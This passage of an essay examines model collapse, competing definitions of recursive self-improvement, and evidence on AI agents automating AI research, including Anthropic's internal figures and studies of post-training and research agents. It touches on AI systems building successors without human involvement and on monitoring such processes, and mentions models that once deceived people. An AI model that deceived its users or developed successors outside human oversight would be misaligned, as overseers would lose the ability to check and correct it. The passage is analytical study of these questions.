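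Many questions about the world fall between these cases. A model trained on distances inferred that City 50337 was Paris, although no sentence in the data stated it. Similarly, known physics and published data might together determine how a compound behaves, even if nobody has measured it. A closed system could then compute the answer, though it would need a good way to detect its own mistakes.

### Model collapse

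A model that trains on its own output can also lose information it already had. Suppose a word makes up 0.1% of the words a model writes, and its successor trains only on a thousand words of that output. There is a 37% chance that the word is missing from those thousand, and if it is, later models in the line are unlikely to recover it. Over many generations, rare words, facts and styles disappear and the output becomes more uniform. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated this.

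The same thing happens in a much simpler model. Fit a bell curve to some data, draw a sample from the curve, fit a new curve to the sample, and repeat. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts the proof that the spread eventually shrinks to zero. With 100 draws per round and the standard maximum-likelihood fit, the variance falls by an average of 1% per round, so only about 37% is left after 100 rounds. (Some researchers also use "model collapse" for what happens in majority-vote training, but there the reward drives the model toward agreement, whereas here the loss comes from sampling.)

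Whether this happens depends largely on whether the real data is kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing the data in each round with adding new synthetic data to all the earlier data. In a simple linear model, when the data is replaced, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it is ten times as large after ten rounds as after one. When the data accumulates, the error grows by a factor of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never reaches 1.65. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors have less effect.

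Theorists disagree about how far this result extends. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites arguments that accumulating data only delays collapse, and a result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. The dispute seems to be partly about whether "collapse" means that errors grow without limit or that the model does worse than if it had been trained on real data alone.

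Researchers agree more on what helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable with purely synthetic data and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) studies systems that collect new real data in every round. It finds that giving the new real data more than a certain weight in training prevents collapse, and that simply pooling real and synthetic data is never the best choice. No general figure exists for how much real data is enough, which Chen and colleagues list among the field's open problems.

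A closed system could keep its original human-written data and reuse it in every round, so model collapse doesn't show that such a system must fail. However, the old data would mostly help the system retain what it had, and wouldn't help it identify which new ideas were good.

### Could a closed system invent a concept?

Byrnes believes that no closed system of language models could come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own weights. He accepts that a system that kept training on its own output would be doing continual learning in his sense, because its weights would change, but he doesn't think it would work. When a commenter asked why not, he declined to argue the point and said time would tell.

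His view of context would explain why, since a model can't write good training material about a concept it doesn't understand. But the experiments on consolidation left open whether many small rounds of training could overcome this limit.

The commenter had pointed to a system that had recently had some success in mathematics, apparently through a process much like human mathematical progress, though it probably hadn't produced useful new concepts. Byrnes replied that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks whether proofs are valid, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

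He is right that this difference is important. People must have had some other way to tell good mathematics from bad, and a system that depends on Lean may have nothing comparable to use in biology or philosophy. But people also checked each other's work. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. Copies of one language model can criticize each other too, but because they have the same weights, they are more likely than people to miss the same mistakes.

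Using a proof checker may not make a system open, either. Lean applies fixed rules and contains no measurements of the world, and a sufficiently careful model could in principle apply the same rules itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) counts a training loop that runs without people as self-improvement, even if it uses outside verifiers. If a system with Lean invented an important new branch of mathematics and learned to use it, few people would dismiss the achievement because of the checker.

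The more serious difficulty is that a proof checker can't evaluate concepts, because a concept is neither true nor false. Lean accepts a useless definition as readily as it accepts the definition of a group. A system could judge concepts indirectly, by checking whether a new definition shortens its proofs or lets it prove things it couldn't prove before, but this signal would be much slower and noisier than the result of checking a single proof.

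Existing systems leave most of this work to people. He and colleagues describe AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that trained on millions of mathematical problems translated automatically into formal language, so most of its concepts came from human mathematics. They also describe Absolute Zero, which creates its own programming tasks and checks them by running code. It doesn't need human-written problems, but the model already had programming concepts from earlier training.

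An experiment could settle the question using a model trained without some subject, such as linear algebra. Researchers would give the model no new human text and let it pose problems, make definitions, reason and train on the results. They would hold back problems that are very hard without the missing concepts. Afterwards, the model would have to solve these in a fresh context and do clearly better than a copy trained for just as long without the new definitions. Disrupting its internal representation of a new concept should also make it worse at those problems while leaving most of its other abilities intact.

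The researchers should run the experiment with and without a proof checker. If the version without a checker succeeded, Byrnes would be wrong. If only the version with a checker succeeded, his narrower point about Lean would stand, but closed systems could still invent concepts wherever a machine can check the work. If both failed, he could be right, or the models could have been too small or trained too briefly. If both kept failing as models and training runs grew, his claim would become more convincing.

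## What counts as recursive self-improvement?

A model that invented a concept and trained it into its own weights would have improved itself, but researchers would disagree about whether to call this recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement has been going on for years by the loosest definition in use, but hasn't started by the strictest. The definitions differ in how much human help they allow and in what counts as the "self."

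### From Good to the Gödel machine

The mathematician Irving John Good described recursive self-improvement decades before it became an engineering goal. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so this machine could design even better machines.

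Good's machine can stay unchanged and design a second machine, which designs a third. The self that improves is the line of machines, and the process is recursive because each machine is better than the last at designing machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good in a similar way, as describing feedback in the development of technology and not necessarily a program that rewrites its own code. Good's definition is also stricter than his argument requires, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the same process.

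Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularize the term "recursive self-improvement", described it as a process within a single system. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) describes a seed AI as an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky distinguishes the improver from the material it works on. In human history, the brain is the improver and culture is the material. Culture has grown faster and faster because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, but the brain has stayed much the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, changes to the material also make the improver more intelligent.

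Suppose a seed AI rewrites the part of itself that searches its memory. That part is now partly the AI's own work, so anything that makes the AI more intelligent, including work by its programmers, may let it rewrite the part again, and better. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can also make itself faster by translating its own code, but only once, because the faster compiler produces the same translation.

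Yudkowsky expected people to do most of the work for a long time and described four stages. At first, the AI can only tidy up code, as a compiler does. Next, it improves a few of its components, but this hardly speeds up the project. In the third stage, it takes over a significant share of the work, but the programmers' creativity still drives nearly all the progress. In the fourth, the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. LessWrong's later wiki entry *Seed AI* defines a seed AI as one that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", which leaves out this period of joint work.

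Both versions assume that an AI's abilities are in code it can read and rewrite. This assumption fits language models poorly, because the program that runs a language model is fairly short and nearly everything the model has learned is in its weights, which nobody can edit the way a programmer edits code.

The most exact of the early definitions comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that rewrites any part of its own software once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Ordinary learning programs improve how they act, he points out, but cannot change the method by which they learn. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its starting software, its goal and whatever its makers know about its surroundings. The goal is typically to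 maximize the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life,

*u* = E[ *r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*) ],

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t* and *T* is the end of its life. The searcher works through pairs of replacement programs and proofs. When it finds a proof that switching to a replacement now gives a higher *u* than leaving the software alone, the machine switches.

"Leaving the software alone" includes continuing to search, so the machine doesn't simply take the first improvement it finds. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and earns one point an hour. A rewrite that deletes the proof searcher would free enough memory to earn 1.1 points an hour, for a total of 1,100. If the searcher would never find anything else, leaving it alone yields only 1,000 points, so the machine should delete it. Schmidhuber's short history of AI, *2006* (2007), explicitly allows for such rewrites.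 But if the searcher would find a way to double the machine's earnings after 100 hours, leaving it alone yields 100 + 900 × 2 = 1,900 points. Deleting the searcher would then be worse, so the searcher could not prove that deletion is better.

The Gödel machine has to pass up every improvement that it can't prove useful, either because no proof exists or because finding one would take too long. Schmidhuber says this shouldn't worry us, since without a proof people couldn't do much either. That seems wrong in practice, because developers regularly try a change to a model's training, see better results and keep it without proving anything. Later systems also rely on testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is an agent that rewrites its own code and keeps changes that do well in tests.

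### What people mean by it now

The term recursive self-improvement "erupted on social media" in June 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, after Anthropic published data on how much of its engineering Claude does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies the term to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic writes that it has not reached this point and that doing so is not inevitable. It places "closing the loop" last in a sequence that began with people writing the code themselves and has now reached agents that hand hours of work to other agents.

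This definition covers only one generation. A system could meet it by building a successor that answers customers' questions very well but is useless at AI research, and the process would end there. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a report on interviews with 25 AI researchers, requires the successor to be better at AI development, so that it can design a still more powerful version.

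Some companies use the term much more loosely, for any process in which AI helps improve models, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the article that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been under way for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes a position in between. It reserves "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that do much of the work of generating, evaluating and implementing successive improvements with limited human direction, and it asks anyone who claims this to specify where people are still involved.

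*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes changes that last for one episode, changes that persist, and changes to the procedures that produce and select later changes. If a model corrects its answer about a tavrium cup, the improvement is local, but if it then trains on the correction, the improvement persists. In the paper's terms, development is recursive only if the model also changes how it chooses which conclusions to train on.

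The survey by Chen and colleagues classifies systems along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behavior in use, its weights through a training phase, the evaluator that scores it, or the research process itself. The second is the role of people, who may review every change, audit the results of an automatic signal, or do neither. This gives twelve combinations, and most published work falls in the four where people audit an automatic signal. SEAL, for example, improves a model's weights using scores that software computes from questions people wrote.

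Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. This conflicts with Anthropic's definition. A system that built its successors without any help but judged them by a fixed exam written by people would meet Anthropic's definition, while Chen and colleagues could still call it bounded.

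Their axes also classify each improvement separately, a limitation they acknowledge. A system that improves its answers, then its evaluator and then its research methods falls into three categories, and nothing records that one system did all of this. The axes therefore can't show how one improvement affects the next, and whether a process is recursive depends on that.

Another way to handle partial cases is to use a scale of levels. In September 2026, researchers in China posted a paper about "the last AI built by humans", which had not been peer reviewed. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the paper defines five levels, with people leading development at the lower ones. At higher levels, a system increasingly identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to address them, and eventually it improves its own method of self-improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026),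 a paper on robot skills, describes what appears to be the same scale, attributes it to Duan and colleagues, and claims only the first three levels for its own system.

| Definition | The "self" | What improves | What makes it recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A line of machines | The design of the next machine | Each machine is a better designer than the last |
| Yudkowsky | One AI with access to its own design | Any of its parts, and so its intelligence | A more intelligent AI can improve the same parts again |
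| Schmidhuber | All the software in one machine | Expected future reward | The part that finds rewrites can itself be rewritten |
| Anthropic | An AI system and its successor | The next model | The successor can build a model in its turn |
| Loose use reported by the Los Angeles Times | Developers and their models together | The next model | Earlier models help to build later ones |
| Chen and colleagues (open-ended) | Any AI system | The system and its standard or means of improvement | Later changes use the altered standard or means |
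| Five-level scale | An AI system that takes over its own development | At the top level, how it improves itself | Each round guides later rounds |

A rule on recursive self-improvement would apply to every large AI company under the loose definition, but under Anthropic's definition it might apply only once people were no longer part of the process. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, started an $875,000 project on the problem in August 2026. It says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of a series from the project, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards.

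### Four hard cases

We can test whether a process is recursive by running the next round of improvement twice with the same resources, once with the improved system doing the improving and once with the old version. If the improved system does no better, its gains have not fed back into the process. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* has a related rule for its robots, and calls a gain self-improvement only if it is measured against a separate line of development kept as a control.

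The test doesn't measure how much people contribute. Chip design passes it, because engineers design new chips with software that runs on older ones and would do much worse with the computers of twenty years ago. But people supply most of the ideas, and few would call chip design a computer improving itself.

AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself, also passes. Its network guides a search for good moves and then trains on what the search finds, so a better network produces better training data. If AlphaZero could learn only from games by an early version of itself, it would probably stop improving sooner. But the update rule, the search procedure and the rules of the game stay fixed, and skill at chess doesn't help anyone write a better update rule. Although the process is recursive within chess, it isn't what Good or Anthropic had in mind, because AlphaZero doesn't design anything.

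A model that trains on its own notes changes itself, but it may not get better at changing itself. The model that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on its own inferences got no better at drawing new ones, so it would fail the test. SEAL does better, because its reward taught the model to write more useful notes on new passages. The process ran for only two rounds, so this is a small amount of recursion.

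Whether an agent improves itself when it edits the software around a fixed model depends on what counts as the self. This software, often called the harness, includes the agent's instructions, tools and memory. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) treats changes to the harness as a fast loop of improvement and changes to the model as a slow one. Since editing the harness leaves the model's weights the same, the agent has improved itself only if the self is the whole agent rather than the model alone. That improvement may be recursive, because an agent that writes itself a better tool for finding bugs can use it on its own software in the next round.

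*Compile Once, Run Cheap* lists several systems of this kind whose developers use the term. In one, called AIDE², an outer agent rewrites the harness of an inner research agent and keeps the changes whose gains persist on held-out benchmarks. AIDE² counts as recursive self-improvement only if some of the improvements also reach the outer agent. Otherwise, the outer agent improves the inner one but stays the same itself.

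The last case is a laboratory where the lab's own model writes most of the code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. There is real feedback here, since Anthropic's next model would almost certainly arrive later if its engineers had only the chatbots of 2023. But by Anthropic's own definition this is not yet recursive self-improvement, because people still choose the goals. It closely matches the third of Yudkowsky's stages, in which the AI does much of the work and the programmers' creativity drives the progress. One Anthropic employee similarly says that people have the ideas and the models implement and test them.

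### Has the term been stretched?

Critics complain that people now call almost anything with a loop in it recursive. *When Intelligence Learns to Invent Itself* gives the example of a model that criticizes its answer and tries again. The model uses more computation to get a better result, but it is no more capable than before. Yang, an interviewee in Der Spiegel (2026), similarly says that what AI companies are doing isn't genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and developers have to check its work line by line.

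*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) compares the field with attempts to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals. Biologists have made substantial progress on some components over seventy years, but they have not produced a living thing. The paper argues that improving parts of an AI system under human direction is likewise radically different from creating a process that sustains itself. The comparison is a useful reply to anyone who treats each new component as proof that the whole is near, but it is less useful for predicting what the components can do. Most parts of a cell do little by themselves, while a model that writes good code speeds up research immediately.

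Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology, told Live Science that self-improving programs have existed for decades, but that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. That requirement is too strict as a definition, though it may well describe what long-lasting progress would need. A system that kept redesigning its training, and got better at redesigning it each time, would be improving recursively even if it always ran on the same chips.

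The word "self" is also ambiguous. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that where we draw the boundary around a system affects what we think it can do. He cites Chen and colleagues' observation that every improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgment. If people wrote the tests that supply this signal, calling the result self-improvement is somewhat misleading. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing a larger unit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole system of AI research and development instead of an isolated agent. That is reasonable for studying how fast AI advances, but it counts the company's staff as part of the "self".

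Others reply that partial forms deserve attention because people will hand over the work gradually. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. *Levels of AI self-improvement* argues that many small gains in hardware, learning, code and organization could together produce a mild form of superintelligence, even if the improvement isn't recursive. Anthropic expects large effects even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because each researcher could still direct far more work.

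These are good reasons to study partial automation, but they don't justify giving it the same name as the complete process. If AI takes over the work gradually, it is more informative to say which parts it does, who judges the results, and whether each round makes the next one better. If people agree on those three points, any remaining disagreement about whether to call it recursive self-improvement is mostly about the term.

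### Changing itself or building a successor

Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber mainly describe a system that changes itself by altering its own weights or the software around its model. The system keeps whatever the change doesn't disturb. SEAL is a modest example. Good and Anthropic describe a system that builds a successor by writing code, producing data or running experiments, and its own weights can stay the same. For example, if Claude writes the program that trains the next Claude, it is helping to build a successor, even if it learns nothing from doing so.

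Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, compares AI successors to children in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*. Each AI creates a better one, which then creates its own successor. He notes that later generations could be quite different from the first if each may also refine what counts as "better". A successor trained from random weights gets only what its predecessor and the developers put into its code, data and rewards.

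Some cases fall near the boundary between a system changing itself and building a successor. If a system trains a copy of itself further and then switches to the copy, it has changed itself, because the new weights come from the old ones. If it trains a new network to imitate its answers, it has built a successor, though a very similar one. A Gödel machine that replaced all of its software at once could count as either.

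The distinction also affects what a rule would cover. One aim of the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is to develop monitoring for "systems that can modify their own behavior". Taken literally, that wording would miss a model that never changes itself but builds a better one. Google DeepMind's description of the risk, which *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes, refers to models "capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". That would cover a model that builds a better one but might miss a deployed model that kept changing itself without contributing to AI research.

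## Can AI systems build better successors without revising their own concepts?

A model that builds a successor doesn't have to change itself, so it may be able to do the work with the concepts it already has. The successor could then learn any new concepts during its own training. How far this approach can go depends on how much of AI research requires concepts that nobody has yet.

### Are existing concepts enough?

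Byrnes imagines sealing a country's worth of human geniuses in a data center and letting them live in a virtual world for the equivalent of a hundred years. Anyone who opened it afterwards would find whole new fields of science. He doesn't think language models with fixed weights would produce anything like this, however long their contexts. He compares them to Grog, a man from 30,000 BC who has to design a cheaper lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) using a database of facts from a thousand textbooks. Grog might look up the safe energy for a pulsed laser, but he doesn't know what a laser is. He would need years of study before the database was any use to him.

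Byrnes's claim concerns fields that don't exist yet, not subjects like lasers, which today's models understand because people have written so much about them. He also warns against concluding that language models can't lead to superintelligence, and he expects that someone will eventually invent an algorithm for what he calls real continual learning.

The commenter who argued with him about notes thought that automating AI research might not take much new learning, because models already know computer science, statistics, deep learning and how to make programs run fast. These subjects have well-developed concepts and, in the commenter's view, still offered many easy improvements. A participant in another online discussion argued that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, so skillful use of the existing ones should be enough for recursive self-improvement. A skeptic replied that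 models don't use the existing ones skillfully.

Anthropic argues from the field's history that AI rarely advances through "eureka!" moments. Ideas such as the transformer and mixture-of-experts models (networks that use only some of their parts for each token) arrive years apart, it says, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

Even these big ideas drew on familiar concepts. Attention, the transformer's method of relating words to each other, was about three years old when researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017. Mixtures of experts date from 1991. A system that was very good at combining existing concepts might therefore have found the transformer. But its inventors may also have come to think about networks differently, and we couldn't tell that from a list of the concepts they combined.

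### Learning from one generation to the next

In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a future in which each version of Claude could build the next without human involvement. Even if no version revised its own concepts, later versions could have concepts that earlier ones lacked.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested treating such a lineage of models as the learner. To a cognitive scientist who knew nothing about language models and studied ChatGPT over several years, it would seem to have learned many facts. It would also seem to have learned from experience, for example by deceiving people less after deception had gone badly. The learning would happen in large steps, with each new version. The commenter admitted that we would normally credit the developers with some of this. But if the learner includes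 the developers, its ability to acquire concepts is unsurprising, since people can acquire them.

A lineage of models developed without people could acquire a concept from text. Researchers popularized the term "chain of thought" in 2022, and the training data of later models includes a great deal of text about it. But if the models had to write such text themselves, Byrnes's objection would apply again, because a model can't explain a concept it doesn't understand.

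A successor can also form concepts that its builder never had. AlphaZero learned its chess concepts from its own games, not from its programmers. A language model could write a training program that produces a system that understands more than the model does. This is probably the best reason to think a builder needn't revise its own concepts. Even Byrnes's view is compatible with this, since he thinks real continual learning would come from code that keeps updating a network's weights, and a model can write code.

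An AI system that builds a successor still needs some way to tell whether the successor is better. In chess, it can use the result of each game. AI research often has no such score, and the evidence so far suggests that this makes a large difference.

### What the companies report

Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 members of its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with AI as they would without it, which the company thinks is also somewhat too high.

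According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast. Faster coding need not speed up research by the same amount, because writing code is only part of research and, Anthropic says, reviewing all the new code has become a bottleneck.

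Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean that real training has become 52 times as fast. Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because they all start from the same code. The task seems to need no new concepts, because there are many known ways to speed up a program, and a model can time each change and keep the ones that help.

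Claude did similarly well on a research problem in AI safety, which asked whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was

(result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is how well the weak model does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two researchers scored about 23% after a week, while a group of Claude agents scored 97% after 800 hours of combined work. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, for example, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

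The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies sell.

To measure judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

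When Anthropic repeated this with 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. On these figures, Claude would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their choices were poor. The test is still useful for comparing models, and its results suggest they are improving.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means AL4 on a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organization. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the work reached AL5, where the AI would also identify the problem.

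Mint reports that Claude led under 1% of the work in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. The rise is large either way. But a model can lead a task in this sense without helping decide whether the task is worth doing. Anthropic also based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily check it.

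OpenAI said in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) doesn't mention this. The claimed time saving is also hard to interpret without knowing which decisions people still made.

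### Changing the plan

Building a successor requires noticing when a plan isn't working. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,338 attempts by AI agents to post-train a model, meaning to improve it after pre-training by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Each agent had ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to raise a model's score on a benchmark.

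The researchers distinguished strategy from execution. Strategy covers the training algorithm, the source of the data and the stages of training, while execution includes fixing bugs and adjusting settings. Let *V* be the best score that any strategy could achieve, *V*(*s*) the best score possible with the agent's strategy *s*, and *r* the score the agent actually got. The shortfall then has two parts:

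*V* − *r* = (*V* − *V*(*s*)) + (*V*(*s*) − *r*).

Suppose the best strategy could reach 90%, the agent's strategy could reach at most 75%, and the agent scored 70%. Executing the same strategy better could add up to 5 points, but the other 15 would require a different strategy.

The agents were good at execution, and their models improved on every benchmark. But only 74 of 3,557 pairs of successive training runs, or 2.1%, involved a change of strategy. The agents' initial choices also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually fine-tuned all of a model's weights, whereas OpenAI's Codex usually trained only a small number of them.

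Rarely changing strategy isn't necessarily a mistake, since starting over takes time and the agents had only ten hours. But they seldom did so even on AIME problems, where their scores stayed close to zero.

To find out why, Lim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a journal for its results, a library of advice on training, and a second agent that diagnosed problems. These additions raised its average score on three benchmarks from 33% to 49%. The model followed all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution, but none of the 21 about strategy. It also wrote a program for reinforcement learning but never ran it.

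The researchers then went back to the middle of one finished run on each benchmark and told the agent to switch to a particular strategy. It did better than in the original run on all three benchmarks, by up to 17 percentage points. When they asked it to reconsider without suggesting an alternative, it kept to its plan every time. The agent had therefore missed some good opportunities to change strategy, but the experiment doesn't show how often a change would help, because it used one run per benchmark and the researchers chose both the moment and the new strategy.

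The agent already had the concept of reinforcement learning and a written recommendation to use it, and it could carry it out when told to. This supports the skeptic's claim that models don't use existing concepts skillfully, but it isn't evidence about whether they can form new ones.

Another participant in that discussion had suspected much the same weakness. They thought models had most of what they needed to generate new ideas but weren't good enough at noticing that their work was going badly and correcting course, and they expected more training to fix this. Lim and colleagues suggest training this skill by splitting a run in two, letting one copy continue while making the other change course, and rewarding the decision that led to the better result.

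### A question without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research whose quality no program can measure. They took a central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differs so much from the old that a model built for tabular data may become unreliable. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

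The agents handled all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled ones the authors had considered early in their own work. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. On the second question, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, although it had about 110 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap".

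AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults while the agents were working. The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims, and both finished with more than half of their budget for the model unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, they found many of the same problems. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

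Two papers are a very small sample, and a newer model might do better. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have favored their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues add that some core team members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have published the reviews and most of the records so that others can judge.

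It is unclear whether these agents failed because they couldn't form a new concept. Many of their faults, such as testing an idea on too little data, were ones any experienced supervisor could have explained in familiar terms. But an agent that runs out of ideas after six attempts may be unable to see the problem in a new way. The paper's contributors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just got stuck.

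Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment at Epoch AI that is closer to Byrnes's claim. Models including Claude Opus 4.8 played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but they didn't improve. This fits Byrnes's doubts about notes, although the models may have had the concepts they needed and failed to improve because they couldn't plan well enough.

### New theorems and new concepts

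A correct proof of a new theorem doesn't necessarily contain a new concept, even though mathematics seems a natural place to look for one because others can check the results. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose programs and tests them automatically, found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49, but the idea of saving multiplications by doing more additions was Strassen's.

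Byrnes wrote in 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frameworks. Opinions like this can go out of date quickly, and people differ about what would count as such a framework.

The skeptic from the other discussion said that merely producing a new definition wouldn't be impressive. A short program could print thousands of definitions like "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and some would probably be new and useful. But it would have been astonishing if a language model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature. The skeptic later thought it plausible that models would form some new concepts where they get quick feedback, but still didn't expect many as useful as the ones people come up with.

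The skeptic had also proposed a test much like Byrnes's, with angular momentum in place of linear algebra. Angular momentum is the quantity that stays constant when a spinning skater pulls in her arms, which is why she speeds up. Someone replied that a near-future model could probably pass, because given several suitable problems it would notice that the same quantity, position × momentum, kept turning up. The skeptic agreed that this wouldn't be very surprising and decided that the test was poorly specified.

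One difficulty was deciding what to remove from the training data. The × here stands for the cross product, an operation on vectors, but physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone developed the cross product explicitly. A model trained on data that includes the cross product has much less left to discover. An experiment with linear algebra would have the same problem, because concepts develop gradually out of other concepts, and there may be no clear point at which a new one begins.

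A better sign of an important new concept is that other people adopt it and use it to prove things its inventor never considered. This can take decades. Évariste Galois was using groups by about 1830, but Arthur Cayley didn't publish an abstract definition until 1854. Nobody can yet apply this test to mathematics that models produced in the past few months. In the meantime, mathematicians could try restating a model's proof in existing terms. If the restated proof is about as short and clear as the original, the model was probably using old concepts in a new way.

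### Which research needs new concepts?

If a model with fixed weights can do a task using familiar methods, the task doesn't require it to make lasting changes to its concepts. Much of the engineering in AI research meets this condition, including making training code faster and improving a model by a known method, and so does reproducing published work. Anthropic reports that models could reproduce about 20% of the results in a benchmark of published papers in 2024, and nearly all of them fifteen months later. The experiment on weak supervision suggests that some searches for new methods don't require lasting changes either, at least when people have chosen the problem and a reliable score.

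The evidence is less clear on whether agents need new concepts to choose a research question or decide when to abandon an approach. They have been bad at deciding when to abandon an approach even when a familiar alternative was available, so better training might help a great deal without giving them new concepts. Some of these decisions may still depend on seeing a field in a new way.

Nobody seems to have tested whether a system could find an idea that changes the direction of AI research. One way to test this would be to train a model only on text written before the transformer, give it plenty of computing power, and ask it to build a better translation system. A fixed metric would score the translations, and the training data would include the ideas that the transformer combines but not the combination itself. If the model or one of its successors arrived at something as good as the transformer,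 existing concepts would have been enough for one of the field's largest advances. If it failed, researchers could add hints one at a time to see how much of the idea had to come from people.

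## Would each improvement make the next one easier?

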